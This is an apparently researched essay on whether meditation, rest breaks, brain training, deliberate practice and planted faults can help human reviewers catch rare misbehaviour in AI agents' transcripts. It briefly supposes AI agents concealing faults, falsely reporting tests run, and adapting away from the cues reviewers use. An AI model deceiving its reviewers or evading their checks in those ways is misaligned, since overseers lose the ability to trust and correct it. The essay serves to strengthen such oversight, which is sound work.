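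*Debiasing the Mind through Meditation* (Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade, 2014) reports one correlational study and three experiments. In one experiment, students listened to a 15-minute recording of either a guided meditation or repeated prompts to think about whatever came to mind. Afterwards, 78% of the meditators resisted the sunk-cost bias in a hypothetical business decision, compared with 44% of the others. The researchers found the same relationship in a paid online sample.

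Williams and Polito tried to reproduce this in two preregistered experiments, whose plans they published in advance. In the first, 47 office workers in Sydney listened to a ten-minute meditation on one occasion and a recording about the English countryside on another. They resisted the sunk-cost bias 38% of the time after meditating and 43% after the countryside recording. In the second, 119 students were each assigned one of the recordings and made two decisions. The meditators resisted the bias in an average of 0.59 decisions out of two, and the control group in 0.55. Neither difference was statistically significant. The second experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a gap as wide as the original one, but it could have missed a much smaller one.

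Williams and Polito also tried to replicate an earlier finding that ten minutes of meditation reduces implicit age bias. Their test measures how quickly people pair old or young faces with good or bad words. They used the original recordings and measures and consulted the original researchers, but found no effect in either experiment.

The sunk-cost replications were less exact. Their meditation was five minutes shorter than the original, which Williams and Polito think may have been too short. The control groups also differed. The original experiment compared meditation with deliberate mind-wandering, which might itself make people dwell on past losses. If so, some or all of the gap between 78% and 44% could come from mind-wandering making decisions worse. Testing this would require comparing meditation, mind-wandering and a neutral recording in the same experiment.

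Another failed replication counts only weakly against meditation courses, because the exercise it tested is a different practice from meditation. Maymin and Langer (2021) reported that a brief online exercise, which mainly asked people to look around and notice three new things, improved answers to 19 of 22 questions about cognitive biases. Other researchers have often cited this result as support for mindfulness in general. *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases* (Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered trials, with 591 and 335 people, that found no effect. It also reports a reanalysis of the original data with standard statistical tests, which found no effect either.

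Research on risk-taking adds little that applies to healthy adults at work. *Calm and smart?* (2015), a selective review, describes a survey of 309 college students in which naturally more mindful students made better gambling decisions, and an experiment in which meditation improved decisions about risk among 18 people recovering from drug addiction. The survey can't separate the effect of mindfulness from that of a cautious personality, and the experiment was tiny and involved people whose decision-making was already impaired.

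### Possible harms

Meditation can also have unwanted effects. Vainre and colleagues note documented cases of psychological distress and physical discomfort among participants. They also cite some evidence that mindfulness courses can make people less helpful to others where conflicts of interest and unequal power are common. That might matter for an overseer who has to report problems with their employer's product, but nobody seems to have tested this.

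There is only weak evidence that meditation courses harm thinking or performance. In the four work trials where people studied partly or wholly at their own pace, the average effect on task performance was −0.19, but the interval was wide (−0.98 to 0.60). The average was 0.34 in trials taught entirely face to face, so an organisation trying meditation has some reason to pay for a teacher rather than an app.

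Lenze and colleagues found one unexpected difference in brain scans. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, shrank in every group over 18 months, as it normally does with age. It shrank by about 20 cubic millimetres more in people who had taken the mindfulness course. Participants' hippocampal volumes ranged from 2,232 to 4,926 cubic millimetres, so the extra loss was under 1%. Lenze and colleagues treat such results as exploratory because they made many comparisons, some of which were likely to reach significance by chance. At 18 months, the meditators' memory scores were no worse than the other groups'.

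### Would longer or better-measured training show more?

Several of these researchers think the trials could understate what meditation can do. The median course reviewed by Whitfield and colleagues had only 16 hours of teaching, and the typical assignment was 20 minutes of practice a day. Lenze and colleagues suggest that even 18 months may be too short, and have funding to follow their participants for another five years. They will mainly study whether meditation and exercise slow decline, rather than whether they can raise a healthy adult's performance.

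If more practice produced larger gains, longer courses should do better than shorter ones. Whitfield and colleagues found no significant relationship between a course's effect and the number, length or frequency of its sessions. Vainre and colleagues found that each extra hour of guided teaching was associated with an increase of 0.02 in task performance, but this fell just short of statistical significance. If the relationship were real and linear, ten more hours would add 0.2. Both analyses are weak tests, because most courses were of similar length and the longer ones may have differed in other ways.

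One trial gave military participants 72 half-hour sessions and reported an effect of 5.2 on a test of matching symbols to digits. Whitfield and colleagues excluded it as an outlier, and including it would have raised their overall average from 0.15 to 0.23. Excluding it left out the most intensive course, but an error or some peculiarity of the trial seems a likelier explanation for the result than meditation. An effect of 5.2 would put the average trained person above practically everyone in the comparison group after 36 hours of teaching, which is little more than twice the median. The comparison group also received no training.

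Another objection is that the tests are unreliable. Whitfield and colleagues point out that the Attention Network Test, a common measure in these trials, gives inconsistent results when the same person takes it twice. This random error widens the spread of scores, which makes effect sizes look smaller. The correction divides the measured effect by the square root of the test's reliability, which is 1 when scores are perfectly consistent. Even with a very low reliability of 0.25, the effect of 0.07 against active controls would rise only to 0.14. Better tests are therefore unlikely to reveal a large benefit from courses of this length.

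Whitfield and colleagues also ask readers to consider more than fifty studies outside their review, many of which did not assign people at random. Some of these compare experienced meditators with other people, so any differences may reflect who chooses to meditate. Intensive retreats, where people meditate for many hours a day, are a better test of whether much more meditation has a larger effect, at least when researchers randomly choose who goes first.

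## Can training keep attention from fading during long monitoring?

Overseers spend most of their time looking at work with nothing wrong in it. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, and several studies have tested whether intensive meditation makes people better at it.

In 1943 the British air force had the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigate why radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. Volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour watch, their detections fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. This decline in detecting rare signals during a monitoring session is called the vigilance decrement. In performance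 curves from three laboratories, people at first detected between about 67% and 85% of signals and ended roughly 10 to 20 percentage points lower. The decline begins within five minutes on some tasks, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (2023).

### Why detection falls

Attention may fade because watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. In support of this, several experiments found a steeper decline when the task was more demanding or people were short of sleep. A rival explanation is that watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. Other experiments support this view, finding that people sometimes did better when the task became more varied or engaging. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss a compromise in which a moderate workload is best. One study found no decline at a moderate workload, but later work has not always reproduced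 this.

In both of these accounts, people become less able to tell signals from non-signals. But they could also miss more signals because their criterion shifts. As the session goes on, they learn that signals are rare and start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated these possibilities by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it. The curve gets flatter if people become less sensitive and moves sideways if they become more cautious. If their attention occasionally lapses, they miss even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani compared the start and end of a session in 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people on a different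 task, supports greater caution and attention lapses as the general causes.

Meditation could plausibly reduce lapses, but there is no obvious reason it would stop people from adjusting to how rare signals are.

Most of this research uses lines, tones or flashes, but overseers mainly have to understand what they read. The evidence on tasks of that kind is inconsistent. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw a set of four three-digit numbers and judged whether the set as a whole came from normal or malicious activity. A fifth of the sets were malicious. Among the 180 people in the analysis, the detection rate fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session, and the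 true change could have been zero.

The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% of decisions to 7%. During a lapse people guessed, answering "malicious" 70% of the time early on and 56% later. Lapses would therefore have made them miss at most about 1.5 of every 100 malicious sets at the start and three at the end, so even training that eliminated lapses would have helped little. The session lasted only twelve minutes, though, and lapses might cause far more misses in the third hour of a shift.

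### When faults are rare

The low-prevalence effect is searchers' tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it can affect someone who has just started searching, because it depends on how common the targets are. Searchers who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner, and they may also need stronger evidence before they report a target.

Signal detection theory shows how strong the second pressure can be. Suppose an overseer wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible. The best cutoff for raising an alarm, measured in standard deviations above the average sound case, is:

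cutoff = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(number of sound cases per faulty case) ÷ d′

For the overseer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.0, this gives:

| Share of cases that are faulty | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 20% | 19% | 3% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.35% |
| 1% | almost none | almost none |

When one case in a hundred is faulty, this overseer does best by approving everything, which makes them right 99% of the time. Their ability to tell good work from bad is the same in every row. Real people probably don't adjust this far, but an employer who rewards the number of correct verdicts pushes them in this direction. Making misses count for more corrects this. If a missed fault counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best cutoff at a 1% fault rate is the same as in the top row.

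A mostly well-behaved AI system creates both problems. At the careful pace Dissanayake and colleagues measured, an overseer could check about 44 coding tasks a day. If 1% of them had a serious fault, the overseer would be given about two faulty tasks a week. At the 26% detection rate from the earlier example, the overseer would catch about one every two weeks. As the system improves, faults become rarer and the temptation to approve everything grows.

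The decline in attention over time may be less of a problem for overseers than the rarity of errors. Most overseers of coding agents read the work afterwards, at their own speed, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people monitor better when they control the pace. They also discuss Peter Hancock's argument that the decline occurs largely because laboratories force people to watch something pointless. In one study of people reading mammograms, where a miss could mean an undetected cancer, sensitivity did not fall over time. But drivers supervising automated cars do get worse at detecting critical events, even in realistic conditions. An overseer who watches an agent live, ready to stop it, is in much the same position.

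### Three months of meditation

The most ambitious attempt to train this kind of attention is the Shamatha Project, named after the Buddhist practice of focused attention that it taught. Researchers randomly assigned 60 experienced meditators, with an average age of 49, to a three-month retreat in Colorado or to a waiting list. The retreat group met twice a day for group practice and discussion with the teacher B. Alan Wallace, and meditated alone for about six hours a day. The waiting-list group lived at home but travelled to the retreat centre for the tests, and had an identical retreat about three months after the first one ended.

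Katherine MacLean and colleagues published the main results on attention in 2010. *No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial*, a later paper by MacCoon, MacLean and colleagues (2014), describes the test and the earlier findings. A vertical line flashed on a screen about every two seconds. One line in ten was slightly shorter, and people had to press a key when they saw it. Before the main test, the researchers adjusted the short line until each person could identify it about 75% of the time.

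After the first retreat, the meditators could detect smaller differences in length than the waiting-list group could, but their detection faded just as much during the session. The method may have hidden an improvement, because the researchers had readjusted the short line at every test, so anyone whose perception had sharpened got a harder task. For the second retreat, they kept the line the same length throughout. The people at this retreat had earlier been on the waiting list. They now detected more short lines than they had then, and their detection faded less.

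In a related test from the same project, people pressed a key for every long line and held back for the short ones. By the end of the second retreat, they could detect a difference in length about a millimetre smaller than before. Their overall accuracy rose by 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy typically fell by about 0.06 over the half-hour test, and this fall was about 0.03 smaller after the retreat. In the first retreat, accuracy also rose, but the fall during the test did not shrink.

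A randomised comparison supports the claim that meditation sharpened perception, but the evidence that it slowed the decline in attention comes from comparing people's results with their own earlier results. By the second retreat they had already taken the tests several times, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The fixed line may also have become easier to see, making the task less tiring. That would not help an overseer much, because the words in an agent's log are already easy to see.

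A waiting list is also a passive control. MacCoon and colleagues note that participants knew which group they were in before the first test, and that a residential retreat differs from ordinary life in many ways besides meditation. One of the older studies they cite partly dealt with this by comparing people on a three-month retreat with the retreat's staff, and also found improved perception. Another found that a three-month retreat made people's reaction times steadier than those of a waiting-list group. *Executive control and felt concentrative engagement following intensive meditation training* (Zanesco, King and colleagues, 2013) reported results similar to the Shamatha Project's after a retreat of only one month.

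### Noticing when a story stops making sense

The laboratory task closest to reading an AI system's transcript is reading a children's story that occasionally turns into nonsense. In *Meditation Training Influences Mind Wandering and Mindless Reading* (Zanesco, King and colleagues, 2016), meditators pressed the space bar to see each word of the story. About every minute and a half, the researchers rearranged the words so that the sentences were still grammatical but made no sense, as in "We must make some circus for the money." The text stayed nonsensical until the reader pressed a key to report it. Readers also reported, when prompted from time to time, whether they were thinking about the story or something else.

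The paper reports two studies. The first tested 29 people from the Shamatha Project's second retreat and had no control group. The second compared people on a one-month retreat with meditators matched for age and experience who stayed at home. Participants were not randomly assigned to these two groups.

| Group | Nonsense words read before noticing, before → after | Off-task when asked, before → after |
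|---|---|---|
| Three-month retreat | 4.3 → 3.4 | 8% → 4% |
| One-month retreat | 2.9 → 2.6 | 13% → 5% |
| Comparison group, no retreat | 4.1 → 4.3 | 9% → 10% |

Practice at the task could partly explain the three-month result. But Zanesco and colleagues found that people from the first retreat did about as well when they first tried the task seven years later. Those people had kept meditating, though, and nobody had measured how well they read before their retreat.

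The second study controls for practice effects, because the comparison group also took the test twice and didn't improve. After adjusting for that group's slight decline, the retreat led people to read about 15% fewer nonsense words before noticing. However, most of the final gap between the groups was there at the start. The retreat group already noticed nonsense more than a word sooner, and the training added about half a word to that lead. The retreat group also took the second test at the end of a silent month, while the comparison group came from everyday life. The benefit may not last a week after people return to work.

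In the first study, Zanesco and colleagues found that each extra hundred hours of recorded meditation went with about 9% fewer nonsense words. But everyone's hours rose steeply between the two tests and there was no control group, so this is hard to separate from the effect of taking the test again.

It is less clear that this training would help people find faults. The nonsense continued until the reader noticed it, so the task measured how soon people caught an error, not whether they caught it. The nonsense was also obvious to anyone paying attention. In an agent's log, the fault might be a single wrong step that isn't repeated, or a test the agent didn't run. Catching those requires understanding the work, and neither retreat improved people's answers to questions about the story. False alarms fell in both retreat groups, so people weren't detecting the nonsense earlier by pressing the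 key indiscriminately. In the second study, though, false alarms fell almost as much in the comparison group.

The nonsense also appeared every minute and a half, far more often than most faults appear in a good AI system. Neither study tested whether meditation helps people who go for hours without finding anything.

### Seven years later

The Shamatha Project retested participants about six months, 18 months and seven years after their retreats. All 40 people who reported their practice at seven years were still meditating. They had meditated for a median of about 1,900 hours since the retreat, and 85% had been on at least one more retreat.

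On the task that required people to hold back their response to short lines, average accuracy did not change significantly over the seven years. The data show that one group kept at least half of its gain for four years and the other for two. After that, the estimates were too uncertain to tell. Reaction times became steadier during both retreats, but that improvement was gone a year later. On the story task, people noticed nonsense after about 3.2 words, about as quickly as at the end of the retreat. They were off task about as often as before the retreat, and their comprehension was worse.

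The follow-up had no untrained comparison group over those years, so it can't show how much of this was due to the retreat. Older participants who meditated more kept more of their accuracy, but healthier or more disciplined people may find it easier to keep meditating.

On average, people made most of their measurable progress during three months of full-time practice, and years of ordinary daily practice afterward at best preserved it. This is the most relevant finding on how far training can improve attention. Some individuals did improve in those later years, but they were already experienced meditators when they joined, with an average of roughly 2,500 hours among those tested on the story task. Gains may therefore level off early, at least on tests like these. A beginner might have more room to improve, or might get less out of a retreat that assumes years of experience.

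### Shorter courses and soldiers

Few employers would send their staff away for three months. In a UC Davis account of the project, the neuroscientist Clifford Saron said that few people can commit that much time and that the minimum training needed to sharpen perception was still unknown.

MacCoon and colleagues tested a smaller amount of training. They randomly assigned 63 people with no meditation experience to an eight-week mindfulness course or an equally long programme of exercise, nutrition and music. Participants practised for about 30 hours at home in addition to attending classes. On almost the same line test as in the first retreat, where a score of 1 is perfect, overall sensitivity went from 0.91 to 0.90 in the mindfulness group and stayed at 0.91 in the other group. The mindfulness group's detection seemed to fade less during the session, but only because it was worse at the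 start.

The trial is evidence that an ordinary eight-week course does little for vigilance, but it is weaker evidence that a longer course would do more. The researchers readjusted the short line at every test, as MacLean and colleagues had done in the first retreat, and with that method even three months of meditation produced no measurable benefit for vigilance. The mindfulness group also showed some sign of becoming better at telling the lines apart, though this depended on the statistical method.

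Soldiers have to stay alert under strain. In 2015 Amishi Jha and colleagues reported that mindfulness training reduced lapses of attention in military groups. This kind of benefit is more believable than the enormous gain in the military trial that Whitfield and colleagues excluded. Fewer lapses would help an overseer on a long or stressful shift, but they wouldn't correct a criterion that has drifted because faults are rare.

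Zanesco and colleagues describe the evidence on mind wandering as mixed for people in less demanding circumstances. Some studies found that it decreased after several weeks of ordinary practice, but a one-week study with an active control found no change in either group.

### Breaks, shorter turns and planted faults

For someone with a full-time job, the three-month retreat would take about 520 working hours, and it cost each participant about $5,300 for room and board. Those hours would cover a ten-minute break in every working hour for more than a year and a half. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rest periods can fully or partly restore vigilance, so breaks address the problem directly, including for people with no interest in meditation. The effect of a break wears off, but an employer can provide breaks every day.

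No good study directly compares breaks with meditation, and the right timing for a break depends on the task. In Mackworth's test, detections fell most steeply in the first half hour. Replacing a two-hour watch with four half-hour turns would avoid the slower decline that came later, but each turn would still include the steep early drop. Shorter turns would avoid more of that drop but require more handovers. Rewards are a less promising substitute, since in one study they improved performance only briefly.

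Breaks and meditation leave faults as rare as before, but an employer could make them more common by planting some. Suppose 1,000 pieces of AI work contain ten real faults. Adding 100 faulty pieces would raise the share of faulty work from 1% to 10% and give overseers 10% more to read. According to the table above, an overseer who cared only about correct verdicts would still catch just 4.5% of faults when 10% of the work was faulty, so the extra faults would not be enough by themselves. But the employer would know where the planted faults were, and could tell overseers when they missed one and attach consequences to those misses.

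This argument comes from signal detection theory, not from a trial with overseers. The experiment by Gyles and colleagues offers one hint that it might work. Participants first practised with malicious activity in half the cases and a message after every error. When the rate then dropped to a fifth and the messages stopped, their criterion stayed steady from the first four minutes to the last four. The practice may have set their expectations, or one case in five may not have been rare enough to change them. Planted faults would also have to resemble real ones, or overseers would learn to find the planted faults and keep missing the real ones.

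## Does practice improve judgement in general, or only the skill practised?

Brain training, like meditation, depends on far transfer. People spend a few weeks on computer exercises for memory or attention in the hope of getting better at other things, such as reasoning. Researchers have looked for similar benefits from chess, music lessons and video games. If any of these worked, an employer could improve its overseers with cheap training that didn't have to change when the AI system did.

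In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practising one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements, which gives some reason to doubt that practice improves judgement in general. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this common elements theory with a student of calculus. Analytic geometry should help the student because the two subjects overlap, but there is no clear reason why Latin sentence structure would. Someone who plays a memory game gets better at holding a few items in mind for a few seconds. Checking an agent's billing code may use that ability a little, but it depends much more on knowing what a refund should do to a bill.

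### What brain training improves

The average effect of training on dissimilar tasks, known as far transfer, is zero once researchers allow for placebo effects and publication bias. Sala and colleagues found this by pooling 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 children, adults and older people. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, even when compared with active controls. The separate estimates of far transfer ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 before those allowances and from −0.03 to 0.02 after them. Gobet and Sala put the placebo effect in memory training at 0.15 to 0.20 at most, about as large as the highest published estimate.

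The early results looked so promising partly because the studies were small, with a median of about 20 people per group. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study of that size has a good chance of detecting only effects of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, and that detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. When a small study reports a gain, the gain is therefore usually exaggerated or due to chance.

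In 2019 a group of 48 researchers defending brain training objected to averaging results across programmes, because each programme is different. This is reasonable in principle, since averaging the results of one good drug and nine useless ones would hide the good drug's effect. Gobet and Sala reply that if some programmes worked, results would vary between programmes by more than chance, and they found no such variation. I see no obvious flaw in this reply for memory training, which many laboratories have tested. The reply is weaker for commercial products such as Lumosity and BrainHQ, which have too few good studies for a proper meta-analysis.

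A second defence is that brain training helps some people and not others. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who improved more at the trained task also improved more on reasoning tests. But this can happen without training having any effect, for example if some people were more alert on the day of the second tests. Large benefits for a minority would also raise the average. If one person in ten gained 1.0 and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.10, well above the corrected estimates. A gain of 0.2 for one person in ten could go undetected, but it would hardly matter for oversight.

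Findings differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an active control. One laboratory in Padua repeatedly found that memory training helped older adults on tasks unlike those they had practised, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. Another team gave its control group a demanding visual search task instead and found no far transfer.

### Speed training and dementia

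A result from February 2026 looks like an exception. *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues) followed up ACTIVE, an American trial that began in 1998 and randomly assigned people aged 65 and over to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to no training. In the speed training, people searched for objects on a screen as the displays became more complex and briefer. Each course had up to ten sessions of about an hour, and some people got up to eight booster sessions over the next three years. The researchers used insurance claims to see who had received a dementia diagnosis by 2019.

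| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Rate of diagnosis relative to no training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 1 |
| Memory training | 45% | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Reasoning training | 44% | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Speed training, everyone | 44% | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed training without boosters | 46% | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |
| Speed training with boosters | 40% | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |

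Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026) describes the last row as a 25% reduction, which refers to the rate of diagnosis over time. The share of people ever diagnosed was about 18% lower, at 40% instead of 49%.

None of the three kinds of training had a significant effect overall. The researchers offered boosters only to people who had finished at least eight of the first ten sessions, who may have been healthier to begin with. Among everyone assigned to training, 43% of those who finished that many sessions later received a diagnosis, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The fairest comparison is between people who finished speed training and were randomly given boosters or not. The diagnosis rate with boosters was 0.81 times the rate without them, with an interval of 0.66 to 1.00, where 1.00 means no effect. The published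 analysis plan didn't mention boosters, which Coe and colleagues call an oversight, since boosters were part of the trial from the start. One of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

The finding may still be real, and it would matter a great deal for public health, but it isn't evidence that brain training improves judgement in healthy adults. The participants were 74 on average, and the finding concerns how many were later diagnosed with a disease, not how well they reasoned. Slowing a decline is different from raising someone above their peak. The reasoning course, the closest of the three to training in judgement, did not significantly reduce diagnoses. It did make people better at the kind of reasoning problem it taught, and that gain was still there ten years later. In a 2019 conference abstract, *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training*,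 Gross, Rebok and Boot, two of them ACTIVE researchers, wrote that such training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

### How much of expertise comes from practice?

If people mostly improve at what they practise, overseers should practise overseeing. How much they could improve this way is part of a long debate about expertise that began with a study of violinists.

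In 1993 Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer studied 30 violin students at a music academy in West Berlin, as Macnamara and Maitra describe in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019). The students were in three groups of ten: those who might become international soloists, good students, and those who would probably become music teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin. The better the group, the more hours it had practised in total. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that deliberate practice largely accounts for differences in performance, even among experts, and rejected "any important role for innate ability" apart from height and body size in some sports.

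Macnamara and Maitra repeated the Berlin study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know the purpose of the study. Practice still mattered substantially, but much less than in Berlin, and hours of practice no longer rose with each level of skill.

*Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) had already pooled 88 studies to estimate what share of the variation in performance between people could be predicted from how much they had practised. The last column of this table gives the correlation, which is the square root of that share.

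| Field | Variation explained by practice | Expected lead of someone who has practised one standard deviation more than average |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 standard deviations |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | under 1% | under 0.10 |

The last row seems discouraging for overseers, whose work is a profession. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, argue that the studies behind it mostly measured something other than deliberate practice. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald counted any structured activity created to improve performance. The original definition also required a qualified teacher who works with one student and sets a goal the student can picture. The student then practises a task that gives immediate feedback and tries again until the result approaches the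 goal. Ericsson and Harwell call simply doing one's job *naïve practice*, so on their view a reviewer who has read transcripts for ten years may have done no deliberate practice.

They excluded the studies that failed their criteria and found that practice explained 29% of the variation in those that remained, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurements. The first figure is easier to defend, because the second depends heavily on how unreliable the measurements really were. The strict definition also conflicts with several papers, quoted by Macnamara and Maitra, in which Ericsson says that performers can design deliberate practice for themselves. In Macnamara and Maitra's own study, practice designed by a teacher explained no more of the variation than practising alone.

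Both sides rely on correlations, which are a poor guide to what a training programme could achieve. Talented people may practise more, which would make practice look more powerful than it is. But if everyone in a profession had practised for the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if it had made all of them far better. In one case from Ericsson's earlier work, a college student with average scores on ability tests practised a memory task for several hundred hours and improved his performance by more than 1,000%. Brain training has not produced comparable gains on tasks people haven't practised.

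### What the best performers did

Research on the limits of human ability should pay special attention to the very best performers, who don't seem to have simply practised more than others. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and chess players. Nearly 90% of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors or as adults did so at only one of those stages. World-class adult athletes had practised their main sport less than athletes one level below them, and had practised other sports more. Nobel laureates in the sciences had worked or studied in more fields than winners of national awards.

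Critics say that studying only the elite can produce this pattern artificially. The researcher Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance go together in the population and that selecting elite performers reverses the relationship. Suppose early success helps people get into the elite, perhaps because young winners receive better coaching and more invitations. Anyone who gets in without early success must then have been unusually good later. Within the elite, early success would look like a disadvantage even though it had helped everyone who had it. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on expertise research, raises the same general objection.

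Güllich and colleagues reply to two statistical explanations, restricted range and regression to the mean, that differ from Nivard's. Choosing people purely by their adult performance would normally weaken a positive relationship between early and adult performance without reversing it, so Nivard's explanation also requires early success to have helped people enter the groups in some other way. Both sides agree that the relationship is positive in the wider population. Güllich and colleagues estimate that athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as others to reach the senior ones.

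At most, this is a reason to test whether reviewers with experience in several fields catch more faults than specialists do. It doesn't show that overseers need less practice, because even the world-class performers practised a great deal, and they were being compared with people just below them.

### When experience produces good intuitions

Some professionals become highly accurate with experience, while others gain only confidence. Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to explain why in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders whose intuitions were often excellent. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what is going on, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with feedback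 that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the signs they were using, including some that were missing from the medical literature. They then built a course to teach those signs to new nurses. A similar project could interview the reviewers who catch the most AI misbehaviour, if those reviewers can be identified.

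AI oversight meets the first condition for some faults. If an agent says it ran a test, a reviewer can check the log for it. Code that wrongly merges back-to-back gym classes fails whenever someone tests that case. But neither people nor Claude Sonnet beat chance at recognising deception in the study by Shi and colleagues, so there may have been few usable cues to learn. An AI system that learns from its reviewers' verdicts could also stop producing the cues they rely on.

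Practice cannot make a weak cue stronger, and people use weak cues inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Where the cues to misbehaviour are weak, even a very experienced reviewer might do worse than a simple formula that weighs them the same way every time.

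Experts may also not notice where their skill ends. Auditors can be good at checking accounts and much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. A programmer who excels at finding accidental bugs may be no better than anyone else at finding a fault an AI system has concealed, and may feel as sure of the verdict as when checking for accidental bugs.

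### Twelve real cases a year

The second condition, prompt feedback, is the harder one for overseers to meet. Consider a reviewer who reads 12,500 transcripts of an AI agent's work a year, or 50 per working day. Suppose that one in 1,000 hides misbehaviour, so the reviewer meets about 12 real cases a year. With the detection rate of 26% and false alarm rate of 5% from the earlier worked example, the year goes roughly like this:

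| What happens | Times per year | Does the reviewer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Catches misbehaviour | 3 | Yes, when someone investigates |
| Misses misbehaviour | 9 | Usually not |
| Flags a sound transcript | 624 | Yes, when someone investigates |
| Passes a sound transcript | 11,863 | No |

The reviewer never learns about the nine misses. They learn more than 600 times a year that they were too suspicious, and only about three times that their suspicion was justified. This would naturally teach them to raise fewer alarms, which would make them miss even more.

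Kahneman and Klein borrow the term *wicked environment* from the psychologist Robin Hogarth for situations where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid, but was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands. A transcript reviewer could also become more confident without becoming more accurate, because a reviewer who flags almost nothing will hear almost no complaints.

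The employer also can't tell whether the reviewer is improving. Suppose a course raised the detection rate from 26% to 30%, as in the earlier example. To detect that change reliably, the employer would need about 2,000 real cases from before the course and 2,000 from after. At 12 or 13 cases a year, one reviewer would take about 160 years to complete each half of the comparison.

### Supplying the feedback

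Planted cases could fill much of this gap, and might also keep reviewers' attention from drifting. The employer takes a transcript in which the agent behaved well, edits it so that the agent misbehaves, and adds it to the reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer misses the problem, a trainer promptly shows them the relevant lines and the check that would have exposed it. The reviewer then gets several similar cases over the following days.

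Planting two cases a day would give each reviewer 500 a year and add only 4% to their reading. A reviewer would need 40 years to see that many real cases. At a detection rate of 26%, they would miss 370 planted cases in the first year and hear about every miss. Investigations of their false alarms would continue, so they would have a reason to become more discerning instead of just flagging more cases. The employer could also measure progress, because ten reviewers would see 2,500 planted cases every six months, enough to detect a rise in the detection rate from 26% to 30%.

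This comes close to Ericsson's original definition of deliberate practice, which involves a teacher, a goal, immediate feedback and repeated attempts. It also requires only near transfer. The improvement between rounds in the coding experiment is encouraging, although feedback may not have caused it. To test whether feedback helps, an employer could give planted cases to all its reviewers and reveal the answers to a randomly chosen half.

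Realistic cases are hard to make, though. The real cases available are those that reviewers found easy enough to catch. Invented cases may be harder, but they may also contain accidental clues, such as an abrupt change in writing style where the edit begins. Prompt, accurate feedback would then teach reviewers to recognise editing.

These problems get worse if the AI model changes every few months. With a new model every four months, each reviewer meets about four real cases per model and catches about one. Ten reviewers together catch about eleven, which is too few to show all the ways the new model can go wrong. If the employer needs a month to find the model's typical failures and turn them into planted cases, reviewers spend a quarter of their time practising on the previous model's faults, during the month when the new model is least understood.

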